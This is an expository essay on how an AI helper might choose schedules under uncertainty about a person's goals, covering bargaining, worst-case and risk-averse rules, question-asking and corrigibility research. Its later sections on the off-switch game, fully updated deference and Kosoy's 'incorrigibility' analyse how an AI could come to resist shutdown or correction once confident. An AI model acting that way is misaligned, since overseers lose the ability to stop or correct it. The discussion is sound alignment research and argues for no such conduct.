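Bargaining can give different results depending on whether the helper makes decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is split equally between two moral theories. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to reduce extinction risk or to support homeless people. A different choice matters a great deal under each theory, and the other matters only slightly. If Jenny bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both together, she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under it, and the result is worth 9 out of a possible 10 under both.

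The same problem arises in Gustafsson's case. If the helper bargains only after the news arrives, and uses each candidate's worst available score as the disagreement point, it has a 60% chance of choosing the option worth 5 to the favoured candidate. The whole plan is worth 3.64 under either candidate, which is more than the 3.4 from following the favoured candidate but less than 4.

A helper could avoid this by bargaining once over plans for every choice the person will ever face. Newberry and Ord regard that as theoretically sound but hopelessly complicated, and recommend using common sense to decide how much to bundle. A year's schedule is a reasonable bundle, since it lets the helper trade late evenings in March for a free August. Another approach is to ration influence over time. Kolker and colleagues describe an earlier system by Ecoffet and Lehman in which moral theories learn to vote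 with a limited budget, so each has a reason to use its votes where it has most at stake.

A rule can also go against a unanimous preference in a single choice if the weights differ between options. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that they should differ, because some theories need forecasts that a machine can't make reliably. In their example, a small firefighting robot can save either a store of scarce insulin or an unconscious patient. One theory, with an initial weight of 0.6, scores the insulin 1 and the patient 0. The other, with an initial weight of 0.4, scores them 4 and 3, so both favour the insulin.

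For the insulin, both theories rely on the same kind of doubtful forecast, so the weights don't change and the average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2. For the patient, the second theory uses a simple rule about saving lives that needs no forecast. Its weight rises to 0.87, and the average is about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. The robot therefore saves the patient, although both theories rank that option lower. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires an overall ranking to put one option above another whenever every theory does.

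Szabo and Modgil don't regard the violation as a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The robot's average gives more weight to the theory with low scores for the insulin and to the theory with high scores for the patient.

The comparison doesn't seem to justify varying the weights for a person's goals from one option to another. An unreliable forecast is a good reason to adjust a schedule's score or improve the forecast, but not to think that the person cares less about health when the helper considers C than when it considers A. With one set of weights for all the options, averaging, majority voting and Nash bargaining all respect unanimity in a single choice.

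### Kosoy's two suggestions

Kosoy considered both voting and bargaining for her AI design, in which each hypothesis about the world comes with its own user. In her first outline, she suggested either normalising the users' utility functions in some way and combining them, or choosing a policy by maximal lottery, with each hypothesis as a voter whose votes are weighted by its prior probability. Later, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she proposed Nash bargaining among all the possible users, each with their own beliefs and utility function. The disagreement point is the policy with the highest expected utility, which the simplest version of her design would choose.

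She added the bargaining because the simplest version doesn't facilitate acausal trade, in which parties that can't communicate each do their part of a deal because they expect the others to reason the same way. That version counts a possible user's utility function only under the hypothesis that they are the user. But people can also care about what happens if a different hypothesis is true, so a deal between the possible users could make all of them better off.

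Kosoy made both suggestions for uncertainty about who the user is. Applying them to U1, U2 and U3, which are candidate utility functions for one person, goes beyond what she suggested. For a user whose own goals are ambiguous, she mentioned only an arbitrary choice or a risk-averse method.

Using the schedule with the highest average utility as the disagreement point removes most of what the bargaining was meant to add. The helper judges every schedule by its own beliefs, so the candidates can't gain from trades that rely on different beliefs. C has the highest average utility, and any lottery that improves on C for one candidate is worse for another, so bargaining from C ends at C. Doubling the health numbers gives A the highest average, and bargaining from A ends at A. Nash bargaining doesn't depend on units once the disagreement point is fixed, but here the units determine the disagreement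 point.

It is also less clear why each candidate should get a share. If the three candidates only reflect the helper's ignorance, at most one of them is the person's goal, and conceding anything to the others benefits nobody. A compromise such as C can still be sensible, but as a hedge against risk to the person rather than as a way to be fair to the candidates. Fairness would matter if health, career and family time were the goals of real parts of the person, each with something to lose.

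## Worst-case and risk-averse choice

Kosoy's "risk-averse method" could be any of several rules, and they disagree about the five schedules.

Maximin picks the schedule whose worst score under any candidate is highest. Minimax regret picks the schedule whose largest regret is smallest. The tail average, known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR), is a schedule's mean score over the candidates under which it scores lowest, up to a stated fraction of the total weight.

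| Schedule | Worst score | Largest regret | Tail average, worst 1/7 | Worst 2/7 | Worst 3/7 | Full average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

Maximin picks D, which never scores below 0.4. Minimax regret must also pick D, because every candidate's best schedule scores 1, so regret is 1 minus utility. Under the tail average, the choice depends on the fraction averaged. Over the worst 3/7, C's tail contains family time at 0.2 and career at 0.6, which average (0.2 + 2 × 0.6)/3 = 0.47, so C wins. Over the worst 2/7, C's tail includes only half of career's weight, and C ties with D. Over the worst 1/7, C's tail contains only family time, and D wins.

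If the employer withdraws E, maximin still selects D, but minimax regret switches from D to C, even though it did not select E when E was available. Without E, the best schedule for family time is D, at 0.4, so C's regret under that candidate utility function is only 0.2. C's largest regret across the candidates falls to 0.4, while D's stays at 0.6.

A lottery can still beat D under maximin if the helper averages each candidate utility function over the lottery's outcomes before taking the minimum. The best lottery gives a 62.5% chance of C, 31.25% of E and 6.25% of B, and its expected utility is 0.44 under every candidate.

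### A worst case over the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli chose their cautious rule because a feasible set has no weights. If R is the feasible set and L(r, x) is the loss from choice x when r is the true reward function, the rule picks the x that achieves

min over x of [max over r in R of L(r, x)]

The loss depends on the helper's task. For planning, it is regret, so the method is minimax regret over the feasible set. For estimating how strongly someone prefers one plan to another, it is the size of the error. Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for that task. If the feasible set were the three candidates and the choice were among the five schedules, the uninformativeness would be 0.6, the largest regret under D. From a figure that high, the helper can tell that even its safest choice could turn out badly.

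In their experiment, a simulated person, Alice, travels along a three-lane road with a ball, a square and a triangle on it, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The program has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. The program receives a total of six demonstrations and comparisons, and the reward functions consistent with all six give answers from −0.62 to 1.02. It reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. A program that picked an arbitrary reward function from the set, as most methods do, could be wrong by 1.64. The guarantee is sound but weak, since the range includes both positive and negative values and so doesn't show which way Alice would rather steer.

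A helper that has weights and ignores them loses expected utility. Maximin picks D, which averages 0.40, over C, which averages 0.60, so it gives up a third of the expected utility to guard against a candidate with a weight of 1/7. It would do the same if that weight were one in a million. For the highly competent person, whose weight on health is 98.8%, A averages 0.99 and maximin still picks D. More evidence makes no difference until it rules out a candidate.

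Maximin does give the helper some protection against bad weights. If career's description is two bits shorter, averaging switches from C to B, while maximin stays with D. But whoever draws up the list of candidate utility functions now has all the influence the weights had.

### Lava, machines and rubbish

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used worst-case planning to protect robots from badly written reward functions. In its example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to meet only grass, dirt and its target. She forgets about lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

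Their method treats the written function as evidence about what the engineer wants. It assumes that the probability of her writing a function rises exponentially with how well the behaviour it produces in the training environment serves her true goal. Because the training environment has no lava, true goals that penalise lava fit the evidence as well as goals that reward it. The robot samples possible true goals and plans for the worst case among them.

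The team trained robots on grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, tested them on maps with 5% lava, and counted the runs that touched lava. The cautious robots touched it less often than robots that followed the written function literally. This held even when the robots had no lava detector and worked from 50 raw measurements of each square. The experiment didn't include a robot that planned for the average of the candidate functions, so it supports doubting the written function more than it supports assuming the worst.

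Planning for the worst goal separately at each step worked better than planning for a single worst goal over the whole route. The team thought this was because no single goal in a limited sample is likely to be the worst for every kind of square. The same caution would keep the robot away from a pot of gold that the engineer forgot to mention, and the team expected that asking her follow-up questions would be an important part of the remedy.

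Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, looked for something between averaging and assuming the worst, since a car that cares only about unlikely disasters might never merge onto a busy highway. Their method, BROIL, maximises

λ × (average) + (1 − λ) × (tail average)

where λ runs from 0 to 1. With a tail of 1/7, C scores 0.2 + 0.4λ and D scores 0.4, so C wins whenever λ is above one half. To handle a candidate that falls only partly in the tail, as career does at 2/7, they compute the tail average over a fraction q as

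max over σ of {σ − (1/q) × E[max(0, σ − X)]}

where X is the score under a randomly drawn candidate. For C with q = 2/7, the best σ is 0.6, and the result is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This form turns the whole planning problem into a linear program, which a laptop can solve for thousands of situations in a few hundred seconds.

In one test, the task was to decide when a factory should replace parts in its ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheap on average but had a small chance of being very expensive, especially for old machines. The test used 2,000 sampled reward functions and defined the tail as the worst 1%. The plan optimized for average reward never replaced anything. The plan optimized for the tail alone replaced parts with some probability in the two middle-aged states and always in the oldest. Intermediate values of λ improved the tail greatly for a small loss in expected reward. The random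 replacements work like the lottery that beats D, because BROIL averages over the plan's own randomness before taking the tail over reward functions.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movement. One simulated robot had to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and it learned from only three comparisons between demonstrations. With a tail of 5% and λ = 0.8, it collected 8.4 pieces per episode and spent less time in the border than a robot that planned for the mean reward, which collected 1.6.

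The cautious robot collected more rubbish, even though planning for the mean gives the highest average over the candidates. The team scored both robots on the intended task, not on that average. The mean reward gave about as much credit for staying in the white area as for picking up rubbish, because the two had gone together in the demonstrations. Many individual candidates penalised the white area, so a robot that hedged against them couldn't score well by waiting there. The team also reported the best λ it had tried, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should.

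Another of their tests is closer to the night-shift problem. A robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes past a region that no demonstration had entered. The candidate utility functions assigned this region values from −1 to 1, and their mean happened to be positive. The arm that planned for the mean spent 13.5 steps per episode in the region, while the cautious arm spent 1.7. Both stayed on the target about equally well.

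Javed and colleagues also found that too much caution can worsen even the worst-case results. In a navigation task, the policy optimized only for its worst candidates (λ = 0) did worse than the one with λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail. They attributed this to unstable training, since the set of worst candidates keeps changing as the policy changes.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of risk-averse choice. Its method infers a probability distribution over how valuable each action is, and derives the distribution over rewards from it. The program receives the reward of every tile on a small grid except one, along with a single demonstration that doesn't show whether the expert would cross that tile. When the program starts from the corner below the tile and plans for the mean reward, crossing has a value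 of 8.0 and going round has a value of 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations from the mean reward, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes round. Subtracting a little more than one standard deviation would have been enough to change its choice.

Their larger test gives less support for caution. On 100 random grids, they compared policies that maximised the average with policies that maximised the average over the worst 10%. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the best policy under the true reward, though scores across the inferred candidates can exceed 100.

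| Method | Policy | True reward | Average over candidates | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reference sampler | Average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Slow reference sampler | Tail | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| New method | Average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| New method | Tail | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |

With the new method, caution lowered the average score by 17 points and raised the tail score by less than one, a gain well within the margin of error. With the reference sampler, which estimates the distribution more accurately, caution raised the tail score by two points and lowered the average by four. Caution about goals seems to need a good estimate of the tail, which is the hardest part of the distribution to estimate. The policy that was best under the true reward scored −4 over the worst 10% of candidates, because it went through areas about which the demonstrations gave little information.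 A cautious helper that has seen little of a person can therefore judge the best policy for them to be too risky.

### Caution in a shared currency

Averaging requires the utility functions to share a unit, and maximin requires them to share a zero point as well. Adding 0.3 to every family-time score doesn't change the preferences they represent or the ranking by average. But it raises C's worst score to 0.5, so maximin switches from D to C. Adding constants doesn't affect minimax regret, but multiplying the scores can. If the helper halves the family-time scores, C's largest regret falls to 0.4, below D's 0.6, so minimax regret also selects C.

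Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, describe a worst-case rule for gambles over money that avoids this problem. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure sum that is exactly as good as the gamble. In their model, a person has several utility functions in mind, works out the certainty equivalent under each, and values the gamble at the lowest of these sums.

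Suppose a gamble pays £100 or nothing with equal probability. If utility equals money, the gamble's certainty equivalent is £50. For a cautious person whose utility is the square root of money, the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the certainty equivalent is 5² = £25. Doubling either utility function, or adding a constant to it, leaves its certainty equivalent unchanged.

The three economists prove that this rule represents all preferences over money gambles that meet some basic rationality conditions and an axiom called negative certainty independence. The axiom says that if a person likes a gamble at least as much as a sure sum, mixing both with the same third gamble doesn't reverse that. It allows for people who are especially attracted to certainty, which ordinary expected utility does not. The rule can also describe someone who has no settled preference between some gambles and chooses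 cautiously between them.

A helper could borrow the idea by pricing the schedules. Suppose last year's schedule was as bad as the worst of the five under every candidate. For each candidate, the helper estimates how much extra pay would make repeating last year's schedule as good as each new one. If a tenth of a point is worth £1,000 under health and career and £3,000 under family time, C is worth £7,000 under health, £6,000 under career and £6,000 under family time. D is worth £4,000 under health, £4,000 under career and £12,000 under family time. C's lowest value is £6,000 and D's is £4,000, so the helper picks C.

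This only works well if money matters about equally under every candidate. Someone who cares most about their career may also care more about pay, so a smaller sum would compensate them for a bad year. The career candidate would then have the lowest prices and determine more of the choices, simply because money matters more under it.

In the original setting, every outcome is a sum of money and more is always better, so all the utility functions rank certain outcomes the same way and caution affects only gambles. The candidate utility functions for the person's year rank the schedules differently even when nothing is left to chance, so caution affects every choice the helper makes.

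### Odd candidates and defaults

Suppose the helper can also leave last year's schedule in place, and that this scores 0.3 under each of health, career and family time. D is better under all three. Then someone adds a candidate with a weight of one in a thousand, under which any change of routine is a disaster, so last year's schedule scores 1 and every other schedule scores 0. Maximin and minimax regret both select last year's schedule.

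Longer lists make this worse. For any schedule, a short program defines a utility function that rates it 0 and everything else 1. Kosoy's weights give every computable utility function some weight, so on a full list every schedule has a worst score of 0 and a largest regret of 1, and neither rule can choose between them. The tail average works much better. With the single odd candidate on the list, it still ranks D above last year's schedule unless the tail is narrower than 0.4% of the weight. Caution therefore works only if the helper keeps its weights and trusts them at least roughly.

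A cautious helper's choice also depends on the reference point it compares its options with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this when they shifted the zero point of their rewards. If one action scores zero under every candidate utility function, a worst-case planner gives it up only for an action that every candidate rates higher. Setting the starting position's reward to zero therefore makes a robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. The team tried three reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour in the training environment, though they expected the right choice to vary with the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists comparison with baseline features among several ways to compute a cautious policy.

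None of the five schedules is better than another under all three candidates, so if the helper measures gains and losses from the person's current schedule, maximin will select that schedule, whichever it is. The tail average also tends to favor the current schedule. Moving from A to C, for example, loses 0.3 under health but gains 0.6 under career and 0.2 under family time. The average change is slightly positive, but the tail average is negative unless the tail covers more than 95% of the weight.

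In one of Brown and colleagues' experiments, the reference point changed which route counted as cautious. The demonstration avoided red squares but did not show how bad they were. When BROIL used only the tail of the total reward, its policy took a short cut through a red square, because white squares might carry a penalty too and the short cut crossed fewer of them. The policy avoided red squares entirely when BROIL measured reward relative to the demonstrator's.

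Caution about which utility function to use may explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, *Caution and Reference Effects*, 2022). A cautious person who is unsure whether a mug is worth £3 or £7 to them will pay at most £3 for it but, if they already own it, ask for at least £7. A helper that reasons this way will be slow to recommend that someone leave their job, and would have been just as slow to recommend taking that job in the first place.

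### Whether averaging is cautious enough

Stuart Armstrong thinks a helper that describes its uncertainty properly does not need a special rule for caution. He applies this to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide to what we want once someone optimises it hard. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, he imagines an agent that knows five things people care about. It also knows that they care about 100 of another 1,000 things, but not which 100. It has 1,000 units of effort to allocate, with diminishing returns.

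If the agent pursues only the five known things, it spends 200 units on each and neglects the rest. If it maximises the expected average of all 105, it spends a little on the others but almost nothing on the few that are 40 times as expensive to improve. Armstrong then builds in the knowledge that human value is fragile by setting the true utility to the lowest of the 105 values. Once 40 of the unknown things are expensive, the chance that people care about at least one of them is about 99%. The agent then raises everything, including the expensive things, while still only maximising expected utility.

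We can do the same for the schedules by adding a candidate whose utility is the lowest of the health, career and family-time scores, with a weight of w and the other candidates kept in their old proportions. C then averages 0.6 − 0.4w and D averages 0.4, so D has the higher average if w is above one half. This is BROIL's calculation for a tail of 1/7, with w in place of 1 − λ. The extra candidate also explains why someone might refuse the lotteries that seemed to beat D. Neither C nor E scores above 0.2 under this candidate, so no lottery between them can reach D's 0.4. On this view, a person who insists on D does so because they want a balanced life, not because they are cautious about their goal.

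Armstrong's later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), argues against maximin. If one candidate utility function already rates the situation as terrible, a maximin agent will give up almost everything of value under the others, with no limit on the loss, for a tiny chance of improving that one score. Armstrong argues that anyone with a good reason to prefer a minimum can include that reason in the average, where the agent can weigh it against other considerations. He says he hasn't fully proved this.

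I find this persuasive for the lava and the unknown tile. The cautious programs did better there largely because, across their candidate utility functions, unfamiliar things were about as likely to be good as bad. Most people would expect surprises like lava to do a robot more harm than good. If Bajgar and colleagues' program had given the unknown tile an expected value a few points lower, planning for the mean would have avoided the tile too.

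The argument is weaker when the helper can't describe its uncertainty well. Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law still applies if the list of candidate utility functions leaves out something that matters, and maximin can't protect a goal that isn't on the list either. A commenter on the later post raised the case of an opponent who places landmines where they will do the most damage. It is right to plan for the worst case there, because the opponent makes it the realistic one.

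A helper's search can have an effect similar to an adversary's, even though nobody chooses a person's goals to thwart their helper. If the helper compares thousands of schedules, its weights and scores probably overrate the one with the highest average. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning completely removes even this simple form of the problem. Averaging corrects for it if the helper's probabilities are right. When they rest on four bits of competence and a guess about description length, giving modest weight to the tail of worst outcomes seems a reasonable precaution, as long as the tail includes enough probability that one odd candidate can't make up all of it.

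## Asking, waiting and keeping options open

A cautious rule limits the harm from a helper's ignorance, while asking can remove some of that ignorance. If the helper acts now, it averages 0.60 with C. It would score 1.00 if it knew which candidate was true, so information is worth at most 0.40 to it.

Suppose it can ask one question, "is it health?", and the person answers correctly. With probability 4/7 the answer is yes, and A scores 1. If the answer is no, career has two thirds of the remaining weight, so B averages 0.67 and beats C's 0.47. The average is now 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 0.67 = 0.86. The value of information is the gain from acting on the answer:

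VoI = E[best average after the answer] − (best average now) = 0.86 − 0.60 = 0.26

A question is worth asking if the value of the answer outweighs the burden on the person. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no positive value if it doesn't change the helper's beliefs, the helper's permissions or the value of the helper's actions.

Value isn't the same as the amount of uncertainty a question removes, which information theorists measure in bits.

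| Question | Average after asking | Value | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it health? | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 bits |
| Is it career? | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.86 bits |
| Is it family time? | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.59 bits |

Asking about career is worth as much as asking about health, although it removes less uncertainty. An answer can even provide a full bit of information and be worth nothing, as when a health-minded person says which of two equally likely versions of the health utility function they hold, and both versions rank A first.

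Looking only one question ahead can also lead to asking too little. If each question subtracts 0.27, asking only "is it health?" gains less than it subtracts. But after a no, asking about career would raise the average from 0.67 to 1. A plan that allows for both questions gains 0.40 and subtracts 0.27 × 10/7 = 0.39 on average, so it is just worth starting.

### Choosing questions about a utility function

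*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied this reasoning to medical decisions. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* says that researchers had generally neglected the trade-off between the effort of asking and the quality of the decision, and describes this work as the main exception.

Their program treats a patient's utility function as an unknown drawn from the utility functions of earlier patients. Each question compares a sure outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The usual method adjusts the gamble's odds until the patient is indifferent, then moves on to the next outcome. The program instead picks the question with the highest value of information, updates its probabilities after the answer, and chooses again. It stops when the expected loss from its current recommendation falls below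 a set threshold.

The program was tested on the recorded utility functions of 51 women considering prenatal tests, which carry a risk of miscarriage, using a model with 108 outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and lost an average of 0.01 to 0.04 in utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The worst single loss was 0.28. Most questions were far from the patient's point of indifference, which made them easier to answer.

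Later work extends the idea to reward functions too complicated to write down. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train a neural network to predict which of two pieces of behaviour a person will prefer. Each answer gives at most one bit, so the choice of pairs matters. Their method picks the pair with the largest

H(answer) − E[H(answer | reward function)]

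where H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is high when the helper can't predict the answer. Subtracting the second excludes pairs that the person would find a toss-up even if the helper knew their reward function. To keep the calculation manageable, the method tracks uncertainty over a small set of directions in which the network's parameters can vary. It needed no more answers than four rival methods and ran much faster.

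This criterion still gives credit for learning things that don't affect the choice. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, prove a bound on how much a learned policy can lose. The part of the bound that feedback can reduce depends on uncertainty about rewards in the situations the best policy would visit. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, so their program asks about uncertain situations that are likely to lead somewhere it currently rates highly. With few labels, it performed nearly as well as with full feedback. By the same logic, a helper needn't ask how bad night shifts are if no promising schedule includes them. *VISTA* (2026), a system that adapts language models to users' values, similarly picks survey questions by how well their answers would predict the responses it needs, and stops earlier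 for some users than for others.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, return to choosing questions by the value of their answers. Their assistant lists several interpretations of a request, simulates the user's answer to each possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' hidden preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. In a test on ambiguous questions, methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty did about as well but asked more. All the users were simulated, and the assistant plans only one question ahead, so it would miss the two-question plan above.

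### Learning while acting

The same assistant asked fewer questions when users could correct its answer afterwards, because a correction can replace a question. Whether a correction can do so for a year's schedule depends on how easily the person can change plans later.

Suppose the person will know their own goal by the end of March, and that a schedule's benefits accrue evenly over the year. A, B, C and E involve contracts that last until December, but the person can drop D at any time. Starting with C yields 0.60. Starting with D yields 0.4 for a quarter of the year and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.85. D is better as long as the person learns their goal before September. This reason to choose D doesn't depend on caution about the worst candidate, but it doesn't apply if the person won't learn their goal.

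### The off-switch game

A person can also correct a helper by stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would allow this. The robot has an action worth U to the person, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or announce the action and wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off.

A rational person allows the action only if U is above 0. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as large as both the average of U and 0. If U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. The robot gains from the off switch because it learns something about U from the person's decision.

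Suppose the helper proposes A, and a veto keeps last year's schedule, which scores 0.3 under every candidate utility function. Compared with that schedule, A gains 0.7 if the person's goal is health and loses 0.3 otherwise. Health has probability 4/7, so imposing A gains 0.27 on average. Announcing A first and allowing a veto gains 4/7 × 0.7 = 0.40 on average, because the person vetoes A unless health is their goal.

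That calculation assumes the person never errs. If they give the wrong response a quarter of the time, whatever their goal, waiting is worth slightly less than imposing A. They must be right at least 76% of the time for waiting to be the better choice. With the highly competent person's weights, which put 98.8% on health, that threshold rises to 99.5%, because a veto would nearly always be a mistake.

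Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general condition for the case where the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the action. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[dπ/dU] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions track U. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. A car driving a toddler to nursery is nearly certain of its task, and the toddler is a very unreliable supervisor, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that when the person's rationality is limited, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

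If designers make a robot less sure than its evidence warrants, it becomes easier to stop but less useful, and this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### Orders from someone who makes mistakes

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives a long series of orders, some of them wrong. A robot infers the person's goal from the orders and does what seems best. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the correct orders. An erratic person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from them.

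These results assume that the robot's model of the person is correct. In simulations where the model left out features the person cared about, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still learned the right goal. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

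They also found a way to detect a missing feature. A robot that acts on the best-fitting goal will follow a first order if that order is best under any goal on its list. If early orders often aren't best under any of those goals, the list is probably incomplete, and the robot should obey. In the schedules example, a lottery between C and E beats D under all three candidates, so no weighting of them ranks D first. If the person orders D once, the helper could treat it as a mistake, but repeated orders for D suggest that the person wants something the list leaves out, such as balance.

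### Fully updated deference

Even with a good list of candidate utility functions, a helper that defers in order to learn has less reason to defer once it has learned. *Problem of fully updated deference*, which uses an example with three possible utility functions, argues that for this reason, making an AI uncertain of its goal won't make it accept shutdown.

Suppose the person, left alone, would score 0.7 under whichever candidate is true. A helper that has to act now expects 0.60 from C, so it should hand control back. But if the person gets that score by acting differently under each candidate, their behaviour shows which candidate is true. The helper then does better by watching until it knows the true candidate and acting on it, which scores 1.00. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off in the meantime.

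Making the person's behaviour uninformative wouldn't prevent this. A person who would pick the same schedule whichever candidate was true can't average more than C's 0.60, and the helper can pick C without them. Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve doesn't help either, because the helper averages over it and acts as if the average were its known goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange about this objection between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defended it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replied that an AI that can still learn will ask permission and act cautiously, and that it becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers gave the true goal zero probability. He said people would probably still be better off with an AI whose goal delivers 99.9% of what they want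 than on their own. He added that watching can do harm, for instance by using scarce resources, so the AI should seek permission for that too.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. At that point, the average of its remaining candidate utility functions may be far from what people value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct.

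A helper that learns from a partly competent person could become confident in the wrong utility function. Mindermann and Armstrong argued that a helper can't use behaviour to test its assumption about how people err. If someone longs for sleep but keeps themselves awake, a helper that has fully updated on their behaviour would be confident and wrong, and would have no reason of its own to give way when they objected. Russell's reply is strongest when the helper's remaining error is small, but that is hard for the helper to check.

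Kosoy listed an "inherent 'incorrigibility'" among the weaknesses of the first outline of her design. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its users, it defers to them only as far as the inferred utility function requires. She hoped that better tools for inspecting an AI's reasoning would make this less dangerous.

### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy has also proposed a constraint that would give a helper some reason to hold back. Her Hippocratic principle requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Formally, at any time T when one might measure the result,

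E[(V_user(T) − V_AI(T))₊] ≤ ε

Here V_user(T) is the expected value, as the user sees it, of leaving the user in control, and V_AI(T) is the expected value, as the user sees it, of letting the AI act. The outer average runs over the AI's hypotheses. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, so a gain under one hypothesis can't make up for a loss under another.

If the person acting alone would repeat last year's schedule, C falls short of it only under family time, by 0.1. Its average shortfall is therefore 0.1/7, or about 0.014. The average shortfalls of A, B and E are 0.13, 0.21 and 0.26, and D has none. A helper that maximises average utility while keeping the average shortfall within 0.02 chooses C. Among the single schedules, a limit of 0.01 leaves only D. Unlike maximin, the rule uses the weights, so an odd candidate with a weight of one in a thousand can add no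 more than 0.001 to the average shortfall. The rule still needs a common unit for the candidates' utilities.

Kosoy sketched a way for an AI to satisfy the principle without knowing the user's utility function. The user keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed. The AI makes short moves that the user might have made, choosing among those that should improve the next report. If the user has a 1% chance of doing something that would corrupt their judgement, and the AI chooses from the most promising fifth of their likely moves, its chance of doing so is at most 5%. The drawback is that the AI can't use plans the user would almost never try.

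An AI under this constraint can resist correction only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless. It isn't enough that resistance looks better on average. However, Kosoy assumes that the AI has reliable, though possibly incomplete, information about the user's behaviour and preferences, so the constraint offers little protection when the AI's model of the user's mistakes is wrong.

### What asking cannot settle

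The person who answers the helper's questions is the same partly competent person whose behaviour left the goal unclear. If they answer "is it health?" correctly only three times in four, the question raises the average to 0.68 instead of 0.86. If they answer correctly 54% of the time or less, asking does not raise the average at all.

Trusting an unreliable answer is worse. Someone might say "health" whatever their goal, because it sounds responsible. A helper that believed them would choose A, which averages 0.57, and would have done better not to ask. Repeating the question doesn't help if the person makes the same mistake each time. Chajewska and colleagues note that different elicitation methods give very different utilities for the same patient, that many people answer inconsistently even after training, and that the results depend on the order of the questions. In their own test, they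 took the answers from recorded utility functions, which avoided most of these problems.

Asking about a preference can also create it, especially when the person hasn't settled what they want. "Would you give up dinner with your children for this job?" and "Would you turn down this job for the sake of a few dinners?" may get different answers, and the person may become attached to whichever one they gave. A helper that chooses questions to reduce its uncertainty would count either answer as a success. Kosoy's safeguard, which uses only the person's policy from before the AI could influence it, doesn't cover answers, because they come after the helper has started talking to the person. The helper would have to work out what the person would have said without its prompting.

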